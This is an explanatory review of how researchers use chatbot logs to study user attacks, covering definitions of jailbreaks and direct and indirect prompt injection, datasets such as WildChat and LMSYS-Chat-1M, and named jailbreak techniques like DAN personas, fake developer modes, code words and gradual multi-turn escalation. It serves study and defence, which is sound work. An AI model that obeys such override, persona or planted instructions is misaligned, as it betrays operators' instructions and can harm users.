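# Attacks by users on deployed chatbots: how real logs are studied, what they show, and the ethics of reading them

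## What a chatbot log contains and what counts as an attack

Some people abuse public chatbots, try to override their instructions, or try to make them break their rules. Most of the evidence about how often this happens, and in what forms, comes from logs, the stored records of real conversations. Researchers have to obtain the logs, sort the messages into categories, estimate what share is hostile, and decide what they may read, keep and publish. Every step after obtaining the logs depends on what the researchers mean by an attack, and the field has not agreed on its terms.

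A deployed chatbot is a program, open to the public or to a company's customers, that answers typed messages with text from a large language model. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples, but many shops and small firms also run one on their websites. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched snapshots of the web for the code of 17 chatbot plugins. They found it on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. Of 200 sites they checked by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

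The provider is the company that makes the model, and the operator is whoever offers it to the public. The operator steers the chatbot with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a helpful and concise financial assistant. A garden centre might restrict its chatbot to plants and opening hours. For each reply, the model processes the system prompt, the conversation so far and any text that the software has fetched, such as product pages. NIST attributes many of these applications' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Providers train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages priority over web pages, but the models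 do not follow this ranking reliably.

### What one record holds

If a visitor asks a garden centre's chatbot when to prune roses, a full record of the exchange contains the question and reply, the time, the model's name, the visitor's IP address and the browser headers. The IP address is the number of the visitor's internet connection, and it can usually be used to find the country and often the city. The headers are lines the browser sends with each request, giving details such as the browser type, operating system and preferred language.

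A turn is one user message and its reply, and a conversation is one or more turns. An attack may be a single turn in a conversation of twenty, or it may spread over several turns that each look innocent alone, so a count of hostile turns can differ a good deal from a count of hostile conversations.

Connection data help a researcher guess how many people wrote the conversations. If forty conversations arrive within an hour from one IP address, with identical headers and the same opening trick, they probably come from one persistent person or a script. The guess can be too low, because a university may put hundreds of people behind one address, or too high, because a phone changes its address as it moves between networks. These data can also help identify a person, which makes the record sensitive.

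Some logs lack the system prompt and the web pages the chatbot fetched. A researcher then cannot see which instruction a user was trying to override, and an attack hidden in a web page appears only as an odd reply to an ordinary question. The message history can also be false. Kaya and colleagues found that eight of the 17 plugins sent the history from the visitor's browser with each new message and did not check its integrity. A visitor could therefore forge earlier turns, including system messages, and a log that stores whatever arrives may contain replies the chatbot never gave.

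### The kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an attempt to use a trick of wording or framing to get a chatbot to produce something its rules forbid. For example, if the provider has trained the model not to swear, a user who asks it to write lines for a foul-mouthed parrot in a play is attempting a very mild jailbreak.

Prompt injection is text meant to replace the operator's or the user's instructions. It is direct when the user types it, as when a visitor tells the garden centre's chatbot that the shop's instructions have expired and asks for a poem about trains. It is indirect when it sits in other material that the chatbot reads. For example, someone might post a review of a spade on the shop's website and include an instruction for chatbots to recommend a rival's spades. The next visitor who asks about spades is then the victim, but would be wrongly counted as the attacker if a study labelled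 the whole conversation "hostile user". About 13% of the online shops that Kaya and colleagues sampled had exposed their chatbots to text from third parties, which makes this kind of attack possible.

An abusive message is an insult, threat or sexual harassment aimed at the chatbot itself. For example, a visitor might call it a brainless watering can without trying to trick it or asking for anything forbidden.

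A log study can count all of these attempts or only the ones that work, and the totals can differ greatly. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, reports that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public competitions achieved their objective.

A plain harmful request, with no trick to get round a model's safeguards, is not a jailbreak, though the two are often grouped together. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They put 264 plain harmful requests to eight models with publicly downloadable weights, then repeated the requests disguised by jailbreak techniques. Across the models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests, perhaps because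 they recognised the disguise or failed to understand the request beneath it. A log study that counts plain harmful requests as attacks is therefore partly measuring demand for forbidden content, while a study that excludes them measures only attempts to get round the safeguards and misses some of the harm.

Curiosity about a chatbot's limits is harder to distinguish from an attack. A user who asks which topics the chatbot avoids has not yet tried to get past a rule. But a user can ask politely about the hidden instructions one turn before trying to extract them with a trick. Because logs do not record motives, researchers have to judge by what the user did, and some will count a conversation as an attack at an earlier point than others.

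Red-teaming is attacking a system by invitation to find its weaknesses. An invited attack may use the same words as an uninvited one, so the text alone doesn't show whether the attacker had permission. An operator can mark the accounts of its own testers, but an outsider with a copy of the log usually can't tell which attacks were invited. Invited attacks also make up much of the public research material. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 datasets, including some from competitions, into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions. Such a collection is good evidence of what attacks look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users try them.

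### Content, technique and target

Many disagreements about categories come from confusing three questions: what the user wants (the content), how the user tries to get it (the technique), and who or what the target is. Maple and colleagues treat the first two as independent. For instance, a user can request hateful text or malware through role-play, and can also request malware in code or in plain words.

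A message can target a rule and a person at once, so identifying its target takes some care. For rules, Damianakis and Psounis used several vendors' documents to rank sources of instructions by authority. The provider's hard rules come first, followed by the system prompt, the user's message, and finally web pages and other fetched text, which should carry no authority. Jailbreaks attack the provider's hard rules, while prompt injections attack the levels below them.

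A user might tell the garden centre's chatbot to ignore its instructions and write an insult to a colleague, Sam. The content is an insult to a private person, and the technique is an instruction override, which makes the message a direct prompt injection. The targets are the shop's instructions and Sam. The message is not classed as abusive because the insult isn't aimed at the chatbot. The message alone isn't enough to tell whether it is also a jailbreak. It is one if the provider's own rules forbid insults to real people, because the override is then a trick for obtaining forbidden output. If only the shop's system prompt rules out the insult, the message is just a prompt injection.

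Small changes to the message move it to a different category:

| What the user does | Content | Technique | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the chatbot to drop its instructions and insult Sam | Insult | Override | The shop's instructions, and Sam |
| Asks for an insult to Sam | Insult | None | Sam |
| Tells the chatbot to drop its instructions and write about trains | Harmless verse | Override | The shop's instructions |
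| Insults the chatbot | Insult | None | The chatbot |

Automatic tools tend to check only one column. A moderation classifier, a program that flags text in forbidden categories, checks content, so it tends to flag the insults but not the poem. A search for typical override phrases will find the first and third messages and miss the other two.

A message can also combine several techniques, and studies label such messages differently. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one category by its dominant mechanism, so the category totals add up to the number of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels per message because they found that attacks usually combine techniques. This keeps more information, but the labels outnumber the messages.

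### The dispute over "prompt injection"

In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, the software developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". Willison had named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. By Willison's test, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else.

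Kaya and colleagues, Damianakis and Psounis, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments (2026)* define the term in much the same way. By this definition, a typed override counts as long as there is a system prompt to override. NIST also recognizes direct injection, but groups it with jailbreaks under the wider heading "direct prompting attack".

Others use "prompt injection" more narrowly. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks from 932 research papers and reserved the term for instructions that arrive through outside data such as files and web pages. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise attributes the attack to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) refers to instructions placed in external content. The narrower definition makes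 sense for a company whose products browse the web for users, because the user is the person to protect, but it leaves no separate term for an override that the user types.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, took yet another route. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, and identified 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users of those platforms had attached. In the texts they then found prompt injection alongside other strategies, such as deception. For them, injection is one of the means and the jailbreak is the thing they count. (The 9.3% is a share of prompts that people posted, some of them in forums devoted to jailbreaking, so it is no guide to chatbot traffic.)

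OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, uses the term "prompt injection" most broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's August 2026 list defines it as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. SC Media reports that OWASP's description widened between 2023 and 2025. Two OWASP-based counts from different years may therefore differ even if users behaved the same.

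The number of attacks in a log depends heavily on how an attack is defined. For example, an invented log contains 70 role-play tricks that seek forbidden content without trying to override the operator's instructions, 30 typed messages that try to override those instructions to get forbidden content, and 5 instructions planted in web pages to divert the chatbot from its task.

| Usage | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
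|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 100 | No separate count; 30 of the jailbreaks use it |
| Iyer and colleagues | 100 | 5 |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 100 | 35, of which 30 are also jailbreaks |
| OWASP, in Infosecurity Magazine | No separate count | Up to 105, if every attempt changed the chatbot's behaviour |

Overrides that ask for something harmless, like the poem about trains, widen the gap. Damianakis and Psounis count them as injections, but Shen and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt by the harmful content it is meant to elicit, which excludes the poem.

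The effect is visible in published figures too. Iyer and colleagues list 316 types of jailbreak against 47 types of prompt injection, a ratio of nearly seven to one. But the jailbreaks include 27 types of "instruction hijacking", and another 7 types, all ways of extracting a system prompt, stand under information disclosure. Damianakis and Psounis would count much of this as injection. If all 34 types moved across, the list would have 289 jailbreaks and 81 injections, and the ratio would fall to about three and a half to one, with no change in the attacks themselves. (These are varieties described in research papers, and say little about what users type most often.)

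The middle usage, which calls an attack direct if the user typed it and indirect if the chatbot read it elsewhere, is the best for studying logs because it keeps typed overrides visible and still separates hostile users from users who are victims. However, applying it requires knowing the system prompt, which the log may not contain. A study can reduce this problem by recording separately where the text came from, whether it tried to displace an instruction, and whether it sought forbidden content, so that others can recount under their own definitions. Damianakis and Psounis found no standard set of attack categories in any of the more than 20 public datasets they surveyed, so anyone comparing numbers from two studies has to check each study's definitions first.

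## Getting hold of real conversations

Researchers have five main ways to get chatbot logs. They can host a free chatbot, ask people to donate their chats, gather conversations users have posted publicly, use the logs of a site they run, or ask a provider for access. The choice affects how many attacks they find, because attackers behave differently when they have an account to lose or think someone is watching.

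### Hosting a free chatbot

To build *WildChat*, the best-known collection, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, which OpenAI otherwise charged for. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to the collection of their chats. They then typed as they would in ChatGPT, and the researchers stored the text along with the IP address and browser headers. The published conversations run from April 2023 to May 2024.

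The chatbots' software recorded each turn separately, along with the history of the chat so far, so a chat of five turns left five overlapping records. The researchers joined these records into conversations by matching histories, IP addresses and headers, and they relaxed the address match when a user's connection seemed to have changed partway through. They started with 2,713,695 turns and ended with 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five conversations per address. Matching errors can hide attacks by splitting a jailbreak built up over six turns, for example, into several shorter chats, some of which look innocent.

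Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from a free website for comparing language models, which required no registration. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two of their choice side by side, or start a "battle" between two random models whose names the site hid. The team published regular leaderboards to keep people interested. From April to August 2023, the site offered 25 models to visitors from 210,479 IP addresses.

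Few of these conversations involve commercial chatbots. The site's default model was Vicuna, which anyone could download, and its mid-sized version accounts for 490,712 of the million conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4 and 2,241 for Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues found that open models without safety measures produced forbidden content more often than commercial ones. Someone who can get forbidden text from a weakly protected model by asking plainly doesn't need a jailbreak, so the collection may contain fewer jailbreaks and more plain harmful requests than the same people would have typed into ChatGPT.

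Hosting a chatbot is expensive. The LMSYS team used several thousand hours of computing time on A100 data-centre chips. The WildChat researchers ran short of money and suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023.

They later resumed it and kept collecting. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, draws on a newer release called WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 31, 2025. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares public datasets and lists WildChat at 3,199,860 conversations from 1,833,730 users, well short of the 4.8 million in the newer release's name. A third version, *WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025), adds answers from more than 50 downloadable models to the existing prompts. It has many more replies but no new users, though it is easy to mistake for an even bigger log.

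### Who uses a free research chatbot

People who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are an unrepresentative sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues expected many of their users to work in information technology. They also noted that people had shared the link on several Reddit forums, whose members may therefore be overrepresented.

The WildChat paper also warns that anonymity may attract people who want conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. A ChatGPT user who keeps asking for forbidden content can lose the account, along with its history and any paid subscription, whereas WildChat users had no account to lose. Anonymity probably raises the share of forbidden requests, though it could also lower the share of elaborate jailbreaks if people saved those for the better-defended commercial products.

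Free access to a paid model attracts different users, including people who can't afford a subscription and people who want to run a large job for free. Many of them have no interest in breaking rules, so attacks make up a smaller share of the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, saw signs of such specialised use. They used an automated tool to sort conversations by task in WildChat, in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in a million conversations from Claude's own website. Coding was popular in all three, but WildChat also contained many requests to write prompts for image generators.

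In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same team found more conversations that explicitly tested the models' capabilities and boundaries, as one would expect from a site that asks visitors to judge models against each other. Not all of these tests are attacks, since a visitor who sets a hard riddle is also testing a model's capabilities. Still, logs from a site that invites testing are a poor guide to how often ordinary users test limits. They also make it harder to distinguish red-teaming from uninvited attacks, because nobody asked these visitors to break the models, but many could reasonably have thought the site was partly meant for that.

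A few heavy users can also distort a collection. When Zheng and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, two of the topics contained many near-identical messages built from one template. The researchers suspected that scripts had submitted them in batches. One person could similarly use a script to add thousands of jailbreak attempts.

The suspension of WildChat's GPT-4 service can mislead researchers studying change over time. During those months only the GPT-3.5 chatbot was open, so people who had come for GPT-4 had a reason to leave. If the number of jailbreaks fell in August 2023, it might be only because jailbreakers had gone elsewhere to use the better model.

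There may also be a bias in the other direction. Yan and colleagues argue that people behave better when they know researchers are recording them. They compared WildChat with their own collection of publicly posted chats, whose writers had no reason to expect a researcher. The same moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 2.9% in the posted chats. This suggests that the consent notice did not make WildChat unusually tame, but it doesn't settle how much the notice restrained users, because people also leave their worst chats out of what they post.

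Finally, a general-purpose research chatbot has no company instructions for users to override. Collections like these can therefore contain many jailbreaks but little evidence of how often people try to take over a company's customer-service bot.

### Donated chats

Users can donate conversations from the products they normally use. An early tool for this was ShareGPT, a browser plugin that let them share a ChatGPT conversation with one click. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) report in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* that it gathered over 400,000 conversations, and that 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service closed the interface that gave access to them.

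Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted to make donating chats easier, so they built ShareLM, a plugin that records automatically. Once a user has installed it and accepted the terms, it saves their chats on supported websites and displays a banner while it is recording. The chats stay on the user's computer for 24 hours before the plugin uploads them, and the user can delete any of them during that time. Each user gets a random identifier, so researchers can follow one person across many chats without knowing their name. The plugin costs little to run, but its developers acknowledged that it did not yet have many users. The delay protects donors, but it also lets someone who insulted a chatbot delete the chat before it is uploaded.

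The wider ShareLM collection holds over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues built it by combining the plugin's chats with datasets that others had already released, including WildChat and conversations from the LMSYS site. Adding the jailbreaks found in ShareLM to those found in WildChat would therefore count many of them twice.

Later projects recruited panels of people and collected their histories:

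- *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States, whom a data company recruited and paid. They had written more than 1.1 million prompts by October 2025, or roughly 420 each.
- Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers a much larger panel of 73,852 people in the United States. The team analysed 3.4 million of their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026.
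- Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, gave participants a personal report on their own chatbot use in return for their data.

Unlike the operator of a free chatbot, a researcher with a panel knows how many people are in it. The researcher can therefore estimate the share of users who ever attack a chatbot, where WildChat can offer only the share of IP addresses. Panel data can also show whether a person tried once out of curiosity or came back every week. But donors know what is in their histories, and a person who has spent months trying to get malware out of ChatGPT is unlikely to hand over the record for a small payment, so panels probably undercount determined attackers. The two panels with published sizes also cover only one country.

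For some products, donation is the only practical way to get conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, using 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. The researchers kept 145 of these after removing very short chats and role-play that had nothing to do with the user's real identity. Excluding that role-play suited their question about vulnerable users, but it would be a mistake in a study of attacks, since role-play is a common way to disguise a forbidden request. The transcripts also lack the settings that users had given their companions, so a reader can't always tell whether a cruel scene followed or broke the rules of the chat.

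### Publicly shared links

ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots let users turn a conversation into a public web page and share the link. Researchers can collect these pages without running a chatbot or recruiting participants. Yan and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for addresses that matched the shared-link formats of five chatbots. An automated browser then opened every page and saved the conversation, along with any extras shown, such as cited sources.

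*sharetrawl* (2026) extends that work with weekly updates. Its maintainer also looks for links in computer code, forum posts, social media and records from security scanners. The maintainer was partly motivated by dissatisfaction with existing datasets, which by the maintainer's estimate lag behind live traffic by six to twelve months and often leave out harmful text. The maintainer gives a version of WildChat as an example. Anyone counting attacks in a public dataset should therefore first check what its publishers removed.

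Users of the social network X can talk to the chatbot Grok in public by mentioning its account in a post, so researchers don't need to look for links to conversations. For *@GrokSet* (2026), researchers downloaded threads that included Grok and dropped those with fewer than two turns.

| Collection | Conversations | Chatbots | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 142,808 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | April 2023 to October 2025 |
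| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 | Nine, mostly ChatGPT and Grok | 2022 to September 2026 |
| *@GrokSet* | 182,707 threads | Grok on X | March to October 2025 |

ShareChat and *sharetrawl* overlap, since 75,226 of the addresses in *sharetrawl* came from ShareChat's list. The sizes also change between versions. The copy of ShareChat used in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, downloaded in August 2026, held 129,584 conversations, about 13,000 fewer than Yan and colleagues had reported, so a study needs to give the dataset's name and download date.

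Shared links are easy to collect, recent and come from real products, but they are the least suitable source for estimating how common attacks are. As the maintainer of *sharetrawl* points out, people share what is funny, impressive or outrageous. They are more likely to post a jailbreak that worked than the failed attempts before it, so a link collection is likely to exaggerate attackers' success. Insults typed in a bad temper will mostly stay private. On X the distortion may be different, because users have an audience and may be provoking Grok for that audience.

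Shared pages also make it hard to tell users apart. They don't reveal the user's IP address, and of the five chatbots in ShareChat, researchers could count users only for Perplexity. Only ChatGPT's and Grok's pages included a time for each turn. If the same trick appears on forty pages, a researcher often can't tell whether forty people copied it from a forum or one person posted it forty times.

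The mix of chatbots in ShareChat depends on which links the collectors found. ChatGPT makes up over 70% of the dataset and Claude less than 1% (946 conversations). Yan and colleagues could not tell real differences in sharing habits from chance in what their search found, and they advise caution in generalising from the smaller groups.

### The logs of one's own site

An organisation that runs a chatbot can study its own users. The garden centre from the previous section knows its system prompt, product pages and testers, so it is best placed to recognise a prompt injection, as long as its plugin does not let visitors forge the chat history.

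Storing the logs costs little, and the main limitation is how few attacks they contain. If the garden centre has 200 conversations a month and one in 500 is hostile, it will see about five hostile conversations a year, too few to compare types of attack or notice a trend. A large retailer would see more, but its results would still describe only its own shoppers and its chatbot's rules. Visitors have more reason to attack a bot that can issue refunds, for example, than one that gives gardening tips. Companies also have little reason to publish the results, since a list of successful attacks on a live shop would embarrass the owner and help the next attacker.

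### The traffic that providers hold

All the public collections together are tiny compared with the traffic of a single large provider. ChatGPT was receiving 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to research by the economist David Deming and colleagues (Harvard, 2025). At that rate, the 5.2 million turns that Yan and colleagues list for WildChat equal less than three minutes of traffic. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the other providers control the rest of the conversations and decide who may study them.

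AI companies publish studies of their own. OpenAI described *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, as the largest study of consumer use of ChatGPT to date. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Google published an analysis of 15 million conversations across its products in July 2026. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic (about 1 million conversations), Microsoft (about 200,000) and OpenAI (about 1 million). These samples are large enough for precise estimates, and they come from products people really use. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sorted the conversations by the kind of work involved, which is little help for studying attacks.

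Company studies leave people out too. Deming's analysis excluded minors, so it can't show whether teenagers taunt chatbots more than adults do. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's business customers, including every company that builds its own chatbot on Claude, so they missed the chatbots where visitors try to override an operator's instructions.

The same researchers give several reasons why providers publish so little. Users tell chatbots private and commercially sensitive things, and reading them can distress staff. There are also too many conversations for people to read, and competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. Zheng and colleagues, writing from outside the companies, put more weight on the commercial motive.

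An outsider can also ask a provider for access. In spring 2026 Anthropic (2026) let three research groups investigate their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations each, through a tool that showed them only summaries. The company found the pilot slow and costly to run. It also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), by a group at Stanford, instead describes this as removing the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. Such a loss is minor for a study of how people work with AI, but it could be most of the evidence for a study of attacks, which may themselves make up only a few per cent of traffic.

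Outside researchers object to this much company control. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review, August 2026), Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel objects that outsiders can't check the figures or find out what the companies left unpublished, which would be a problem even if every published number were correct.

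Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, which is meant as an independent source. It combines seven existing datasets of chats that users had agreed to share, with 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. No company chose what went into it, but it inherits the selection effects of the datasets it combines. If the Observatory found twice as many jailbreaks as a company had reported, a reader could not tell whether the company had undercounted or the volunteers were unusual.

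A real check would require outsiders to draw a random sample from a provider's logs and count the attacks by their own definition. Anthropic's pilot came closer to this than anything before it, since the researchers chose the questions and were free to publish unwelcome answers. But Anthropic kept the final say over which data to share, and the researchers never saw the conversations behind the summaries, which Anthropic acknowledges makes sorting errors hard to catch. Providers have a good reason to keep private chats from strangers, and it is reasonable for them not to publish working methods of evading their safeguards. They could still publish how many attacks they count and exactly how they define an attack, which would at least let outsiders compare companies and notice when a definition changes.

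## Jailbreak attempts found in logs

Most public evidence of what jailbreakers type comes from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of conversations from free research chatbots, and from prompts that people have posted online. The same few techniques recur in all of these sources, and many users paste in text that someone else wrote. It is harder to learn from the logs how often jailbreaks work, because the usual measure of success is crude. The logs also show little about what has changed since 2024.

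### The recurring techniques

The most familiar technique is the persona, in which the user tells the chatbot to play a character who ignores its rules. One example is "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which first appears in Shen and colleagues' data in a Reddit post from January 2023. Other users ask for the forbidden material as part of a story, script or game. Some claim authority or an exemption, for example by telling the chatbot it is in a special developer mode. Others disguise the wording, such as by using code words or burying the request in a translation exercise. A user can also split a request over several turns, starting with innocent questions and gradually moving towards the forbidden one. Many attempts combine these techniques, as DAN does by giving the chatbot a persona that also claims to be exempt from the rules.

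Three studies list jailbreak techniques from different sources. Shen and colleagues examined prompts posted online. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, drew on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues classified the attacks that students made in a contest.

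| Technique | Posted prompts | Research logs | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | DAN; pairs of characters, one of whom breaks the rules | Evil chatbots; sexual characters | Role play |
| Fictional frame | Invented worlds; narratives | Play scripts; games | Stories, jokes and imagined scenarios |
| Authority or exemption | Developer mode; a claimed exception to the rules | Telling the chatbot that it is free of its limits | Administrator mode; appeals to experts |
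| Disguised wording | Not among the main strategies | Code words; requests nested in another task | Misspellings, encodings and rare languages |
| Splitting over turns | Not covered | Not covered | Gradual escalation |

The last row reflects how the researchers collected their material. People usually post a jailbreak as a single text, and WildTeaming used only single-turn conversations. About 41% of WildChat's conversations have more than one turn, so WildTeaming left out a large part of the log, including every attack that a user built up gradually. None of these studies shows how often ordinary users split their requests across turns.

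### Mining techniques from logs

The WildTeaming researchers wanted to know which tricks people use to attack chatbots when nobody has asked them to. They started with the single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged either the user's message or the reply. To remove plain harmful requests, they sent the messages to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,850 whose answers another classifier judged harmful.

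The researchers read about 200 of the messages and defined 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 write out the plain request behind every message in the set and list the tactics the user had added, including any not among the 35. It found 105,438 examples, or about six per message. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers grouped definitions with similar meanings, which left 5,688 distinct tactics. Role play and coded language were among the most common themes. The researchers also found tactics that earlier lists had missed, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the request as a joke.

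The total of 5,688 probably overstates how many different attacks people use. The original 35 tactics include asking politely, fixing the format of the answer and demanding a certain style, all of which are also common in ordinary prompts. GPT-4's instructions described every message as a jailbreak, which could have led it to list tactics even when the user had only asked for an obscene story. The same procedure found about two tactics per prompt even in three public sets of safety-training prompts that the researchers considered too tame to prepare a model for real attacks. The much higher rate in user messages, six per message, suggests that users do combine techniques, but some of the six are likely to be ordinary phrasing.

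*WildTeaming at Scale* also concludes that the logs contain a wider variety of tactics than collections of posted jailbreaks. The same procedure found 510 distinct tactics in 666 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. But the logs supplied about 25 times as many messages, so some of the extra variety must come from the larger sample.

### A few copied prompts, used many times

Although users have many tactics to choose from, plenty of them don't write their own jailbreaks. The *WildChat* researchers found that many of the jailbreak prompts in their log were exact copies of texts circulating online. They counted the seven most prominent, using IP addresses to estimate the number of users. Dividing the uses by the addresses gives the fourth column here:

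| Prompt | Uses | IP addresses | Uses per address | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

More people tried DAN than any other prompt, but Narotica was used far more often because its users kept coming back. A chatbot like this one keeps a persona only within a single conversation, so users have to paste the prompt again each time they want it. Someone who used Narotica eighteen times had probably found a prompt that worked and was using it for its purpose. Other repeat attackers test one new trick after another, and a simple count of attempts doesn't distinguish the two groups.

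The averages probably hide large differences between users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction in the English part of the same log produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some requested nearly the same story repeatedly, a few of them for months. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the log fell from 34% to 7.1%. If jailbreaks are similarly concentrated, most of Narotica's users may have tried it once or twice while a handful used it hundreds of times.

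The number of people is uncertain too. Gupta and colleagues merged IP addresses from the same region that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. The same proportional reduction would give about 164 people for Narotica's 211 addresses, with roughly 24 uses each. If several people shared an address, the average would be lower. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops over time, compared WildChat with Microsoft logs that identify users by account and cookie. It describes WildChat's method of identifying users as far less reliable and treats results about individual WildChat users with caution.

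Most of these prompts were attempts to get sexual content. Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, whose names suggest this purpose, account for 6,470 of the 9,845 uses, about 66%. This fits the rest of the log, where sexual content made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, and Gupta and colleagues labelled 10% of the English conversations as sexually explicit. A high count of jailbreaks in WildChat is therefore mainly evidence of demand for erotica that the chatbot would otherwise decline to write, and is a poor measure of attempts to obtain malware or instructions for violence.

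### Who writes the prompts

Shen and colleagues studied where such texts come from. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared from 803 accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of these users were amateurs with a passing interest, since 632 of the accounts posted a jailbreak only once. But 28 users kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active user posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and soon adapted them to newer models.

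The researchers also grouped similar prompts into 131 "jailbreak communities", though the people who posted them need not have known each other. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked pairs that were sufficiently alike, and used an algorithm to find clusters among the links. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones spread over about seven sources and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt prompts that work, while other prompts disappear soon after they are posted.

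These figures measure the supply of jailbreaks but not how many people used each prompt, since thousands of readers may have copied it or none. The name Alphabreak is among the main keywords of one of Shen and colleagues' 11 largest clusters, but only the WildChat log shows that the prompt was used 356 times from 72 addresses. Public collections can also miss prompts or find them late. One cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and some members had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

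*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, and attacks that succeeded against one model often failed against another. By contrast, the best of Shen and colleagues' 2023 prompts, written for ChatGPT, succeeded in more than 90% of tests on each of four other companies' models. Copied prompts may therefore have become less likely to work across models, but the two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

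### What counts as a success

The last column of the WildChat table gives the success rate. The paper counts a jailbreak as successful if either of two moderation classifiers flags the reply. No one checked whether the user got what they wanted or whether the reply could do any harm.

Zheng and colleagues used a similar measure for LMSYS-Chat-1M. They counted a conversation as an "attempt" if OpenAI's classifier flagged any of the user's messages, and as a "success" if it flagged any of the model's replies. They also tested several of the models on the same 50 jailbreak conversations from the log.

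| Model | "Attempts" | "Successes" | Ratio | Success with the same 50 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95% | Not reported |
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% | 66% (a later version) |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 | 94 | 54% | 34% |
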